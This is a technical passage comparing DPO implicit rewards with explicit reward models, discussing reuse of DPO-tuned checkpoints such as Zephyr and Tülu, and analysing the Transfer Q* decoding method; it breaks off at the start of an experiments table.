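Controlled experiments train both types of reward model on the same preference pairs. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) did this with Reddit summaries and kept the training examples in the same order. The implicit reward had lower accuracy on held-out pairs at three model sizes and with four random seeds.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained models of 2 and 7 billion parameters on one of three preference datasets and tested them on that dataset and five others. The explicit reward model won 52% of the comparisons with the implicit reward model on new pairs from the training dataset, and over 90% on the other datasets. Across all tests with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

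They also changed the prompts and the answers separately. Models trained on summaries of Reddit posts had to judge summaries of news articles, and models trained on UltraFeedback had to judge new answers to prompts from the same dataset, written by Llama 3 8B. The implicit reward did worse in both cases.

The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using either an explicit or an implicit reward model to label its new answers. One round of ordinary DPO had raised the Gemma model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. A few points of accuracy can matter when a model trains on its own answers, because those answers move away from the original data.

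Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, separated changes of wording from changes of subject. They trained both types from the same six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. For the wording test in chat, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. Average accuracy was:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
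|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

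The fifth row shows the clearest failure. The implicit reward's accuracy falls from near-perfect to chance when the solutions are written differently, even though the subject is still mathematics. On an entirely new subject, though, the explicit reward model had no consistent advantage, and the implicit reward trained on chat was better at judging mathematics and code. Razin, Lin and colleagues don't explain that result, but they suspect that other factors also affect generalisation.

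Lin and colleagues found no consistent gap between DPO and the explicit reward model on new pairs from UltraFeedback, while the later experiment found a gap of more than ten points. Training settings may explain some of this difference. Lin and colleagues tuned their settings on UltraFeedback and gave DPO two passes through the data and the explicit reward model one. The studies also seem to disagree about unfamiliar data, but Lin and colleagues tested on other chat, question-answering and summarisation datasets, which may be closer to a change of wording than to a switch from chat to mathematics.

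### Why new wording causes errors

An explicit reward model calculates its score from the hidden representation of the whole answer, which reflects the answer's meaning. If "Yes" and "Sure" have similar representations, raising the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure". A DPO-tuned model's implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. "Yes" and "Sure" compete for the same position in the answer, so making one more likely takes probability from the other.

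A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose each answer is one token, four tokens start with a probability of 0.25 each, and training uses one pair that prefers "Yes" to "No". As in the theorem by Razin, Lin and colleagues, training changes only the final scoring layer, so the hidden representations stay fixed. The explicit scores below assume that the representation of "Sure" is close to that of "Yes", and "Never" to "No".

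| Answer | In the training pair | Log-ratio after training | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Preferred | 1.13 | 2.0 |
| No | Dispreferred | −2.87 | −2.0 |
| Sure | Absent | −0.87 | 1.8 |
| Never | Absent | −0.87 | −1.8 |

Both reward models rank the training pair correctly, but the implicit reward doesn't distinguish "Sure" from "Never". The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so training changes only the scores of those two tokens, and "Sure" and "Never" lose probability in equal proportion. The theorem shows that, for one-token answers absent from the training data, the implicit reward stays at exactly 50% accuracy however long training continues. An explicit reward model can rank these answers correctly if the hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones.

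The implicit reward can do worse than chance when answers are longer and all the weights are trained. In a test with four small models, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the dispreferred ones disagreed. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models remained perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, because training can lower the reward of an answer that means the same as a preferred one but uses different tokens.

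The problem seems smaller when only the prompt is new. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) proves a bound on the implicit reward's error for new prompts. Razin, Lin and colleagues note that the answers in this setting are the same as in training.

Other explanations have less support. One is that a DPO-tuned model has the harder task of learning to write good answers as well as recognise them. To test this, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, even though the DPO-tuned model couldn't produce any correct routes.

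This is possible because a model can separate right from wrong answers by a reward margin of δ without raising the probability of a correct answer by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model finds a correct route once in a trillion attempts, the tuned model could recognise correct routes while still finding one less than once in 45 million attempts. The gap between checking answers and writing them that Swamy and colleagues describe may still help explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, but it doesn't explain why the implicit reward ranks answers less accurately.

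*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* suggested two further causes. DPO's loss applies to every token, while the explicit reward model's loss applies only to the last one, and subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities may make optimisation harder. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested both ideas by training explicit reward models on the representations of all the tokens, and implicit ones without a reference model, but neither change explained the gap.

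### How the theory and the tests fit together

The theory of DPO guarantees that a policy with the right implicit reward exists, but not that training on a limited set of pairs will find it. In the "Yes" and "No" example, a policy that also raised the probability of "Sure" would reflect a general preference for agreement. The policy in the table fits the training pair just as well, and gradient descent finds that one. The training data is just as ambiguous for explicit reward models, but they give similar rewards to answers with similar representations, which is often closer to what people meant.

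More varied data would reduce the difference. If the example also included a pair that preferred "Sure" to "Never", both reward models would rank all four answers correctly. Real datasets can't include every way of phrasing an answer, so the implicit reward is most reliable for answers worded like those in the training data. A user can check this by scoring some labelled pairs, then paraphrasing the answers and scoring them again.

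A developer with access to the preference data can also train an explicit reward model starting from a DPO-tuned model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from different versions of Tülu 3 8B. The best one from the DPO-tuned version scored 68.7% on RewardBench 2, and the best one from the SFT version scored 68.2%, so DPO training made little difference to how well the model worked as a starting point.

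But this kind of explicit reward model learns to score complete answers, while the log-ratio gives a number for every token without further training. The accuracy tests all use complete answers, so they don't measure how well the log-ratios identify good and bad tokens within an answer.

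## Why are DPO-tuned models published and reused as baselines?

DPO made preference training cheap enough for small teams, and several of them published their models together with the data, the code and the SFT model. Other researchers could then build on an aligned model without training one themselves. Some uses, such as further training, require only the tuned model, but those that depend on the log-ratio also require the exact reference model and the details of the loss.

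### From Zephyr to Tülu 3

Later DPO-tuned models followed the example of Zephyr-7B, a chat model that Hugging Face released in 2023. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open base model, and used no human labels. They first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a dataset generated with GPT-3.5. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models, scored by GPT-4. They paired the highest-scoring answer with a dispreferred one picked at random from the other three, because always picking the worst would have made the pairs easier and less varied. They then ran DPO for three passes through the data with β = 0.1.

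On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, while Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times larger and went through RLHF, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Zephyr won 90.6% of the time and Llama 2 Chat 70B won 92.7%. Both benchmarks test chat. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Zephyr's accuracy was only 12.7%, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta / README.md*. GPT-4 also labelled the training data for Zephyr, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that as a judge it favours long answers and models trained on its own output.

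They also tested what each stage contributed, using one pass through the data per stage:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the preferred answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO clearly raised the MT-Bench score, but its gain on AlpacaEval was smaller than the margin of error. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers made it worse, so the gain came from comparing preferred answers with rejected ones. Without SFT, the model struggled even with the format of a conversation.

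The Allen Institute for AI soon applied Zephyr's settings to larger models. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) built Tülu 2 by fine-tuning Llama 2 at three sizes and then training each model with DPO on UltraFeedback. The settings worked without changes up to 70 billion parameters, and the model of that size was the largest public DPO-tuned model at the time. The table gives scores before and after DPO.

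| Parameters | AlpacaEval | Multilingual questions | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 → 85.1 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 54.7 → 56.3 |
| 13 billion | 78.9 → 89.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 61.5 → 61.6 |
| 70 billion | 86.6 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

DPO made all three models better at chat and had little effect on most other skills. Multilingual performance fell sharply in the two larger models, probably because both training stages used mostly English text. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this drop was large enough to lower the average.

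Tülu 3 followed in 2024, built on Llama 3.1. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) added training data for mathematics, coding, safety and precise instructions. They built their own preference dataset of 354,192 pairs by comparing answers from the Tülu 3 SFT models with answers from other models. After DPO, they trained the models further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

| Release | Base model | Preference data | SFT checkpoint public? |
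|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | Yes |
| Tülu 2+DPO, 7B to 70B | Llama 2 | UltraFeedback | Yes |
| Tülu 3 DPO, 8B to 405B | Llama 3.1 | Tülu 3 preference mixes, partly from its own SFT models | Yes |

For Tülu 3, the institute published separate checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. It did the same for OLMo 2 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025), which it built from its own base models.

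### Do the usual reasons explain the reuse?

Decoding researchers adopted these models early. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) write in *Transfer Q\** that work based on DPO led to the freely available fine-tuned models they call baseline models. Their method uses such a model to steer decoding toward a new reward. Availability only partly explains this reuse, since many open models were never trained with DPO.

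There are so many DPO-tuned models because DPO training takes little compute. Tunstall and colleagues' runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, which is at most about 64 GPU-hours. Larger models need far more, and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model took about a week on 512 TPU cores. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues chose DPO for Tülu 3 because it was simple and efficient to experiment with, while research into PPO would have cost more. Low compute requirements explain the reuse less well, because someone who downloads a finished model pays nothing for its training, whatever the method, and because they also make it easier to train a new model instead.

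Public data and code can also lead people to copy the recipe rather than reuse the model. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) applied Tülu 3's SFT data, preference data and training settings to a separate 7-billion-parameter base model to produce new SFT and DPO models. Some of the answers in the data came from Tülu 3's SFT models, so they were on-policy for Tülu 3 but not for Moxin. Public data also helps people who reuse the finished checkpoint, because they can check which preferences it learned and which test questions were in its training data.

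The case for reusing a DPO-tuned model as a baseline is stronger when the SFT model it was trained from is also published. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Mistral 7B SFT β* identifies that model as the starting point for Zephyr's DPO training, and both models have an MIT licence. With both checkpoints, a user can calculate log-ratios between them and measure what DPO changed, as in the Tülu 2 table.

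The remaining reason is theoretical. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the baseline model's distribution has the closed form from the derivation of DPO. Every tuned model has this form if r is its own implicit reward, so the assumption is informative only if that implicit reward is close to the reward behind the preference labels. Zephyr's model card includes the complete DPO training log, which makes a rough check possible. These are its results on held-out pairs:

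| Passes through the data | Loss | Accuracy | Implicit reward, preferred | Implicit reward, dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.496 | 79.7% | −0.02 | −1.53 |
| 0.98 | 0.529 | 82.8% | −0.53 | −1.96 |
| 1.96 | 0.602 | 82.8% | −1.87 | −4.24 |
| 2.99 | 0.752 | 78.1% | −4.52 | −8.31 |

The loss was lowest after about a fifth of the first pass. By the end it was above 0.693, the loss of a model with no DPO training. The model still ranked 78% of the pairs correctly, but it was far overconfident, since its average margin of 3.8 corresponds to a 98% chance that the preferred answer wins. The average log-probability of the preferred answers had also fallen by about 45, the likelihood displacement described earlier. The size of Zephyr's implicit reward is therefore a poor measure of how strongly GPT-4 preferred an answer.

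Tunstall and colleagues got their best MT-Bench score after three passes over the training data. Developers usually publish the checkpoint that gives the best chat answers, even though it can match the theory less well than an earlier one.

Tülu 3 departs from the formula for another reason. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues trained the final models with length-normalised DPO. Setting its implicit reward, β/|y| times the log-ratio for an answer of |y| tokens, equal to the reward plus a constant c(x) for the prompt, and solving for the policy, gives

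$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y) + c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right),$$

where c(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Of two answers with the same reward, one twice as long has a log-ratio twice as large. A method that applies the standard formula to a Tülu 3 DPO model therefore mistakes length for reward. The same mismatch may have contributed to the low score of Tülu 3 8B DPO on RMGAP.

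### A starting point for reinforcement learning

Tülu 3's separate checkpoints show how scores changed at each stage:

| Model and test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B, average of 12 tests | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
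| 405B, average of 10 tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| 405B, competition mathematics | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

DPO accounts for most of the average gain at every size, but much of that gain comes from the chat test AlpacaEval 2. Without that test, DPO's contribution falls to 2.6 points for the 8B model, 1.8 for the 70B model and 0.3 for the 405B model. Reinforcement learning then raised the 405B model's average on the remaining tests by about one point, more than DPO had. It helped most in mathematics, where software can check the answers. The 405B model's score in competition mathematics dropped after DPO, then rose above the SFT score after reinforcement learning.

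Running DPO first plausibly helps reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which can improve a model only on problems that it sometimes solves. DPO raised the 8B model's score in competition mathematics from 31.5% to 42.0%, so more attempts would earn a reward from the start. But the table can't show how much this mattered, because it includes no model that went straight from SFT to reinforcement learning.

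Safety scores fell by two to six points during the DPO stage at all three sizes, so the SFT checkpoint is also worth testing for anyone who needs a cautious baseline model.

### Further rounds of preference training

A DPO-tuned model can also be the starting point and reference model for another round of DPO on new data. Companies do this when they update a model in a series of campaigns. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this practice at Meta in *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming problems in three consecutive DPO campaigns, each starting from the previous checkpoint. They used five procedures to choose settings such as β and the learning rate, some of which learned from earlier campaigns, while one followed a fixed schedule.

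With four of the five procedures, the best score was lower in the third campaign than in the first. Only the fixed schedule, which made small changes to β and the learning rate each time, ended higher. This evidence is weak because each procedure was run only once, and three of the four drops were 0.062, the smallest difference between any two scores in the results. The scores also came from small batches during training. Problem difficulty varied between campaigns, which could change the scores even if the model stayed the same.

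A repeat with up to three runs per procedure gave different results. The average score fell for two procedures, stayed the same for two and rose for one, and no difference between procedures was statistically significant. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect that another round of DPO will reliably improve a model, but they don't establish that repeated rounds do harm.

Choosing the right checkpoint may matter more. In a separate test of a single campaign, one run rose from 0.062 to 0.500 and ended at zero. Its final checkpoint would be a useless baseline, although an earlier one had solved many of the problems.

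Repeated rounds also change what a log-ratio means. Suppose every round reaches its optimum and uses the previous checkpoint as its reference model. The log-ratio between the last model and the original SFT model is then

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{r_t(x,y)}{\beta_t} + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

If two answers' rewards differ by 1 in each of two rounds, with β = 0.1 in the first and β = 0.5 in the second, the first round adds 10 to the difference between the answers' log-ratios and the second adds only 2. Comparing the last model with the SFT model therefore mixes the rewards of all the rounds. To isolate the last round, a user needs the checkpoint just before it.

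### Labelling new pairs and extrapolating weights

A developer who has run out of preference labels can run iterative DPO by using the tuned model's implicit reward to compare responses. In the earlier experiment with Gemma, two rounds of this raised the win rate by only one percentage point, far less than labels from an explicit reward model did.

Some algebra helps explain the small gain. Let π₀ be the SFT model and π₁ the DPO-tuned model. Suppose the new labels follow the probabilities that the implicit reward predicts, and the next round uses π₁ as its reference with the same β. If training reaches its optimum, the result is

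$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Every difference between log-ratios doubles, which gives the policy that the original objective would have produced with β half as large. In this ideal case, the extra round moves the model further in the same direction without adding any information about what people want. In practice, developers usually record only which answer has the higher implicit reward. Those labels carry no uncertainty, so the log-ratios can grow without limit. Sampling errors and changes in which answers the data cover can also move the result away from the ideal.

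It's possible to move further in the same direction without any training, by extrapolating the weights. If θ stands for all the weights of a model, the new model is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \theta_{\mathrm{SFT}}).$$

*Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) presents extrapolation as a way to speed up alignment. The calculation is trivial, but it requires the weights of two checkpoints, so it works only when both are published.

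In a simple model whose log-odds are linear in its weights, extrapolation multiplies all differences between log-ratios by 1 + α, which is equivalent to dividing β by 1 + α. The table continues the example from the derivation of DPO, where the reference model gives answer B a probability of 0.2, B's reward is 1 higher than A's, and β = 1.

| Model | Difference between log-ratios | P(B) |
|---|---|---|
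| SFT | 0 | 0.20 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.40 |
| Extrapolated, α = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| Extrapolated, α = 1, or one ideal round of new labels | 2 | 0.65 |
| Extrapolated, α = 2 | 3 | 0.83 |

A real network is not linear in its weights, so the equivalence is at best approximate and becomes less reliable as α grows. Even when the approximation holds, extrapolation can reduce quality. It may help if DPO training stopped early, but many published models are already far from their reference. Zephyr's average margin of 3.8 means a difference of about 38 between log-ratios, and α = 0.5 would raise it to about 57. If quality has already begun to fall with distance from the reference, extrapolation will probably lower it further.

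### What a reused model brings with it

A baseline model's training data can also affect the results of decoding methods built on it. According to Ivison and colleagues' Tülu 2 paper, UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark for common misconceptions. A model trained on UltraFeedback may score high on TruthfulQA partly because it has seen the questions, and a decoding method that uses the model would share this advantage. Tests on UltraFeedback prompts have a similar problem when the baseline is Zephyr or Tülu 2, because both models were trained on those prompts.

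A DPO-tuned model's answer length also carries over when the model is reused. DPO made the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model's answers 40% longer on average. It made the smallest Tülu 2 model's answers 15% longer, but they were still only about half as long as Zephyr's.

DPO-tuned models can also differ widely in safety. On prompts designed to provoke hateful text, Zephyr gave toxic responses 64% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2+DPO model did so 0.5% of the time. Both were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, but they had different base models and SFT data. Tülu 2's rate was already 7% before DPO. Hugging Face warns on Zephyr's model card that removing the datasets' built-in alignment improved the model's MT-Bench score but made it likely to produce problematic text on request. A decoding method that lowers toxicity can therefore lower it much more in Zephyr than in Tülu 2.

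Licences are another limit, because an MIT licence on a model's weights doesn't settle whether its developers had the right to use the training data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues excluded ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, from Tülu 3 because the users who shared the conversations had not agreed to their use in training. They also removed the ShareGPT portion of UltraFeedback. Tülu 2 had used about 114,000 ShareGPT examples, roughly 35% of its SFT data. Zephyr is built on Mistral, whose pretraining data is unknown.

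When the SFT checkpoint is missing, a user might try to compare the tuned model with the original base model instead. The resulting log-ratio is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}.$$

The second term measures how SFT changed the probability of the answer. It rewards anything that SFT made more common, including the format of a chat reply, so it can outweigh what the model learned from preferences.

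Many recent open models finish training with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, and developers still reuse them. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) built models for law, tax and journalism by continuing to train open-weight Qwen reasoning models. The larger one averaged 78.5 across their benchmarks, compared with 73.0 for Qwen3.5-397B, the model it started from. They put the GPU cost of its final training run at under $450,000 and the total cost of development at about $40 million, most of it for research, infrastructure and experiments that they can reuse. Because they started from an open model, they didn't have to pretrain one, but they had no control over the data it was trained on.

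A model whose last training stage was reinforcement learning can still be a baseline for a decoding method that samples completions and scores them with a separate reward model. A method that relies on the log-ratio also needs the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, and the closed form applies only if training included a KL penalty, which many reasoning set-ups switch off. If the developers also published their DPO checkpoint, as the Allen Institute did for Tülu 3, a user can choose that instead but will lose whatever reinforcement learning added.

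## How does Transfer Q* decode toward a new reward from a DPO baseline?

Transfer Q* steers a language model toward a reward that the user chooses at decoding time. For each candidate token, a DPO-tuned model completes the answer and a reward model scores the result. Tokens that lead to high-scoring answers become more likely. In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, Transfer Q* earned higher rewards than earlier decoding methods, but a 100-token answer requires about 500 times as much generation as ordinary sampling.

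### The value that decoding needs

Let s be the prompt plus the answer so far, and a a candidate for the next token. An ideal decoder would multiply the SFT model's probability for each token by a factor that depends on the token's value:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{dec}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Here Q\* is the highest expected final reward any policy could achieve after token a. Unlike the Q\* in the analysis of DPO's token log-ratios, it subtracts no KL penalty for later tokens. The coefficient α resembles β but applies to one token at a time. The formula maximises the expected Q\* of the next token, minus α times the KL divergence between the decoder's next-token probabilities and the SFT model's.

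Q\* is unknown because calculating it would require the best possible policy, and a user who had that policy wouldn't need to steer decoding. Decoding methods therefore differ mainly in what they use in place of Q\*.

ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search), which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li introduced in 2024, scores the unfinished answer with an ordinary reward model and adds a multiple of that score to each candidate token's log-probability. This takes little compute because it needs no rollouts. But the reward model was trained on complete answers, so its score for half a sentence may not predict how good the finished answer will be. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) attribute ARGS's poor results in their own tests to this mismatch. A variant called PARGS trains the reward model on partial answers, on the assumption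 that each deserves the same label as the full answer. If both answers in a preference pair begin with "The capital of France is", those words are labeled preferred in one and dispreferred in the other.

Controlled decoding, from Mudgal and colleagues, trains a small extra network to predict the expected final reward if the SFT model generates the rest of the answer. However, the steered model generates the rest, and its continuations should be better than the SFT model's. The table shows how much this matters in the film example, using α = 1 and starting from the SFT model's probability of 0.60 for "Not".

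| Who finishes the answer | Value of "Not" | Value of "Fairly" | New P("Not") |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model (controlled decoding) | 3.8 | 4.6 | 0.40 |
| Ideal DPO-tuned model, β = 1 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 0.79 |
| Best possible policy (Q\*) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.80 |

The SFT model undervalues "Not" because it often follows that word with "good", which the steered model would rarely do. The DPO-tuned model's values are much closer to Q\*, and Transfer Q\* relies on this.

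A good baseline also makes each rollout more informative. With one rollout per token, "Not" comes out ahead of "Fairly" 98% of the time using the DPO-tuned model in the table, compared with 50.5% using the SFT model. This is because the DPO-tuned model nearly always picks the better ending.

The example is favourable because the DPO-tuned model is exactly optimal for the reward in question. If a baseline instead followed "Not" with "good" 90% of the time, its rollouts would give "Not" a value of 2.4, and the decoder would avoid the token that leads to the best answer.

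### The algorithm step by step

Transfer Q* repeats the following loop for every token of the answer:

```
text = prompt

repeat until the answer ends:
    candidates = k tokens drawn from the baseline's top choices
    for each candidate a:
        rollout  = baseline completes (text + a)
        value[a] = target_reward(text + a + rollout)
        if the baseline was trained for a different reward:
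            value[a] = value[a] * weight(rollout)
        score[a] = value[a] / alpha + log P_baseline(a | text)
    append the candidate with the highest score to text
```

The baseline model proposes the candidates, generates the rollouts, and supplies the probabilities that the values adjust. The ideal formula adjusts the SFT model's probabilities instead. In the film example, the baseline already gives "Not" a probability of 0.68, and reweighting raises it to 0.84.

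Restricting the search to k candidates reduces computation, but a token that DPO training has made very unlikely will rarely be among them, no matter how high its value is under the new reward. A baseline with severe likelihood displacement could therefore prevent the decoder from finding good answers.

Suppose the baseline gives two candidates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their rollouts earn rewards of 1 and 2, and α = 1.

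| Token | Baseline probability | Rollout reward | Probability × e^reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 1.63 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 2.96 | 0.64 |

In their May 2024 preprint, Chakraborty and colleagues sample the next token from the new probabilities, so they choose B 64% of the time. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they always take the token with the highest score, which is B.

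The effect of α depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If the scores were ten times as large, the rollouts would get 10 and 20, and B's probability would exceed 0.9999 with α still at 1. Reward models have no standard scale, so a value of α that works with one may be far too small for another.

### What the theory guarantees

In direct transfer, the simpler case, the baseline model is already the best policy for the target reward under the KL penalty. The value of a token is then the average target reward of the baseline's rollouts. Theorem 1 of the Transfer Q* paper covers only this case.

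Its first part limits how far the decoder's expected reward can fall short of the highest possible:

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big) - \alpha h.$$

Here ρ\* is the policy that maximizes expected reward without a penalty, and β is the coefficient from the baseline's training. The quantity h measures how far the decoder's next-token probabilities move from the baseline's, summed over all positions in the answer.

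The first term comes from the baseline and can be large. If a single answer is best, ρ\* always gives that answer, and the KL divergence is the negative of its log-probability under the SFT model. In the film example, "Not bad" has an SFT probability of 0.27, so with β = 1 the term is 1.31, but the ideal DPO-tuned model actually falls short by 0.39. For a longer best answer with a log-probability of −45 and β = 0.1, the term is 4.5. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no policy can fall short by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the second term is large.

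The second term is more useful. It reflects the fact that the decoder can't have a lower expected reward than the baseline. At each position, the decoder could keep the baseline's probabilities and pay no penalty, so it moves away from them only if the expected value rises by at least the penalty. The proof of this step never uses the reward on which the baseline was trained. With exact values for the target reward, the decoder would therefore match or beat any baseline, even one trained for something else. (Chakraborty and colleagues suggest choosing the α that minimises αh, but the bound is tightest when αh is large.)

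This guarantee requires exact values, while the algorithm uses one rollout per candidate. The guarantee also applies to sampling from the reweighted probabilities, not to picking the highest-scoring token. Suppose the baseline gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their values are 1 and 2. With α = 1, the first token has the higher score, so the NeurIPS version always picks it and gets a value of 1. Sampling averages 1.1 with the unmodified baseline and 1.23 with the reweighted probabilities.

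The theorem's second part limits how far the decoder moves from the SFT model. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max and the answer has T tokens,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{\beta} + \frac{T}{\alpha}\right) r_{\max}.$$

With r_max = 1, β = 0.1 and α = 1, the limit is 110 for a 100-token answer. The baseline's training contributes 10 and decoding contributes 100. For a 1,000-token answer, the limit is 1,010.

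The limit grows with length because the decoder applies the final reward again at every token. In the film example, the reward of 6 for "Not bad" raises the probability of "Not" and then that of "bad". An optimal DPO-tuned model's log-ratio reflects the reward only once, so an α of 1 in decoding can move a model much further than a β of 1 in training. The actual divergence may be well below the limit, since reweighting has no effect at positions where all the candidates have the same value.

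### When the baseline learned a different reward

Most users will want a reward that no published model was trained on. Indirect transfer handles this case by correcting the rollouts. If r is the target reward, r_BL the baseline's reward, and β the same for both, the closed form from the derivation of DPO gives the best policy for r in terms of the baseline:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{BL}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{BL}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

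The exponential is the importance-sampling weight of each rollout. An answer counts for more when its score under the target reward is higher than its score under the baseline's reward, as if the rollouts came from the policy better suited to the target reward.

The weights become extreme when β is small. Suppose a candidate token has two rollouts:

| Rollout | Target reward | Baseline reward | Weight, β = 0.5 | Weight, β = 0.1 |
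|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |

The plain average of the target rewards is 1.5. The weighted average is 1.88 when β = 0.5 and almost exactly 2 when β = 0.1, because nearly all the weight then falls on the second rollout. With β = 0.1, a difference of 3.8 between r and r_BL, the size of Zephyr's average margin, would give a weight of about 3 × 10^16. Averaging many rollouts would help little, since the one with the largest weight would usually determine the result.

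A user can compute r_BL as the implicit reward from a public pair of SFT and DPO checkpoints, up to a constant for each prompt that cancels when the weights are normalized. The target reward must still be on a scale comparable to that of r_BL, and a reward model's raw scores may not be.

Substituting the log-ratio into the formula has a further consequence. The baseline's probabilities cancel, which leaves

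$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Exact indirect transfer thus aims at a policy that retains nothing from the baseline's DPO training. The baseline only provides better samples for estimating the values. A user who wants to keep Zephyr's general helpfulness and add brevity would need a target reward that includes both.

The published algorithm doesn't fully carry out this plan. The equations use next-token probabilities from π_r, but the algorithm's score uses the baseline's, so some of the old preferences remain in the output. The weights also need a separate normalising factor for each candidate token, because each token leads to a different set of possible completions. The algorithm generates one rollout per candidate and doesn't specify how to estimate this factor. With a single rollout, dividing the weight by the sum of the weights always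 gives 1, which reduces indirect transfer to direct transfer. Without the division, the weight could multiply a single reward by 22,000.

### The experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested direct transfer in six setups, using models with about 7 billion parameters. HH-RLHF is a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Nectar is a Berkeley dataset of ranked chat answers.

| Setup | Prompts | Baseline model | Target reward model |
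|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UltraFeedback | Zephyr-7B-α | Mistral 7B |
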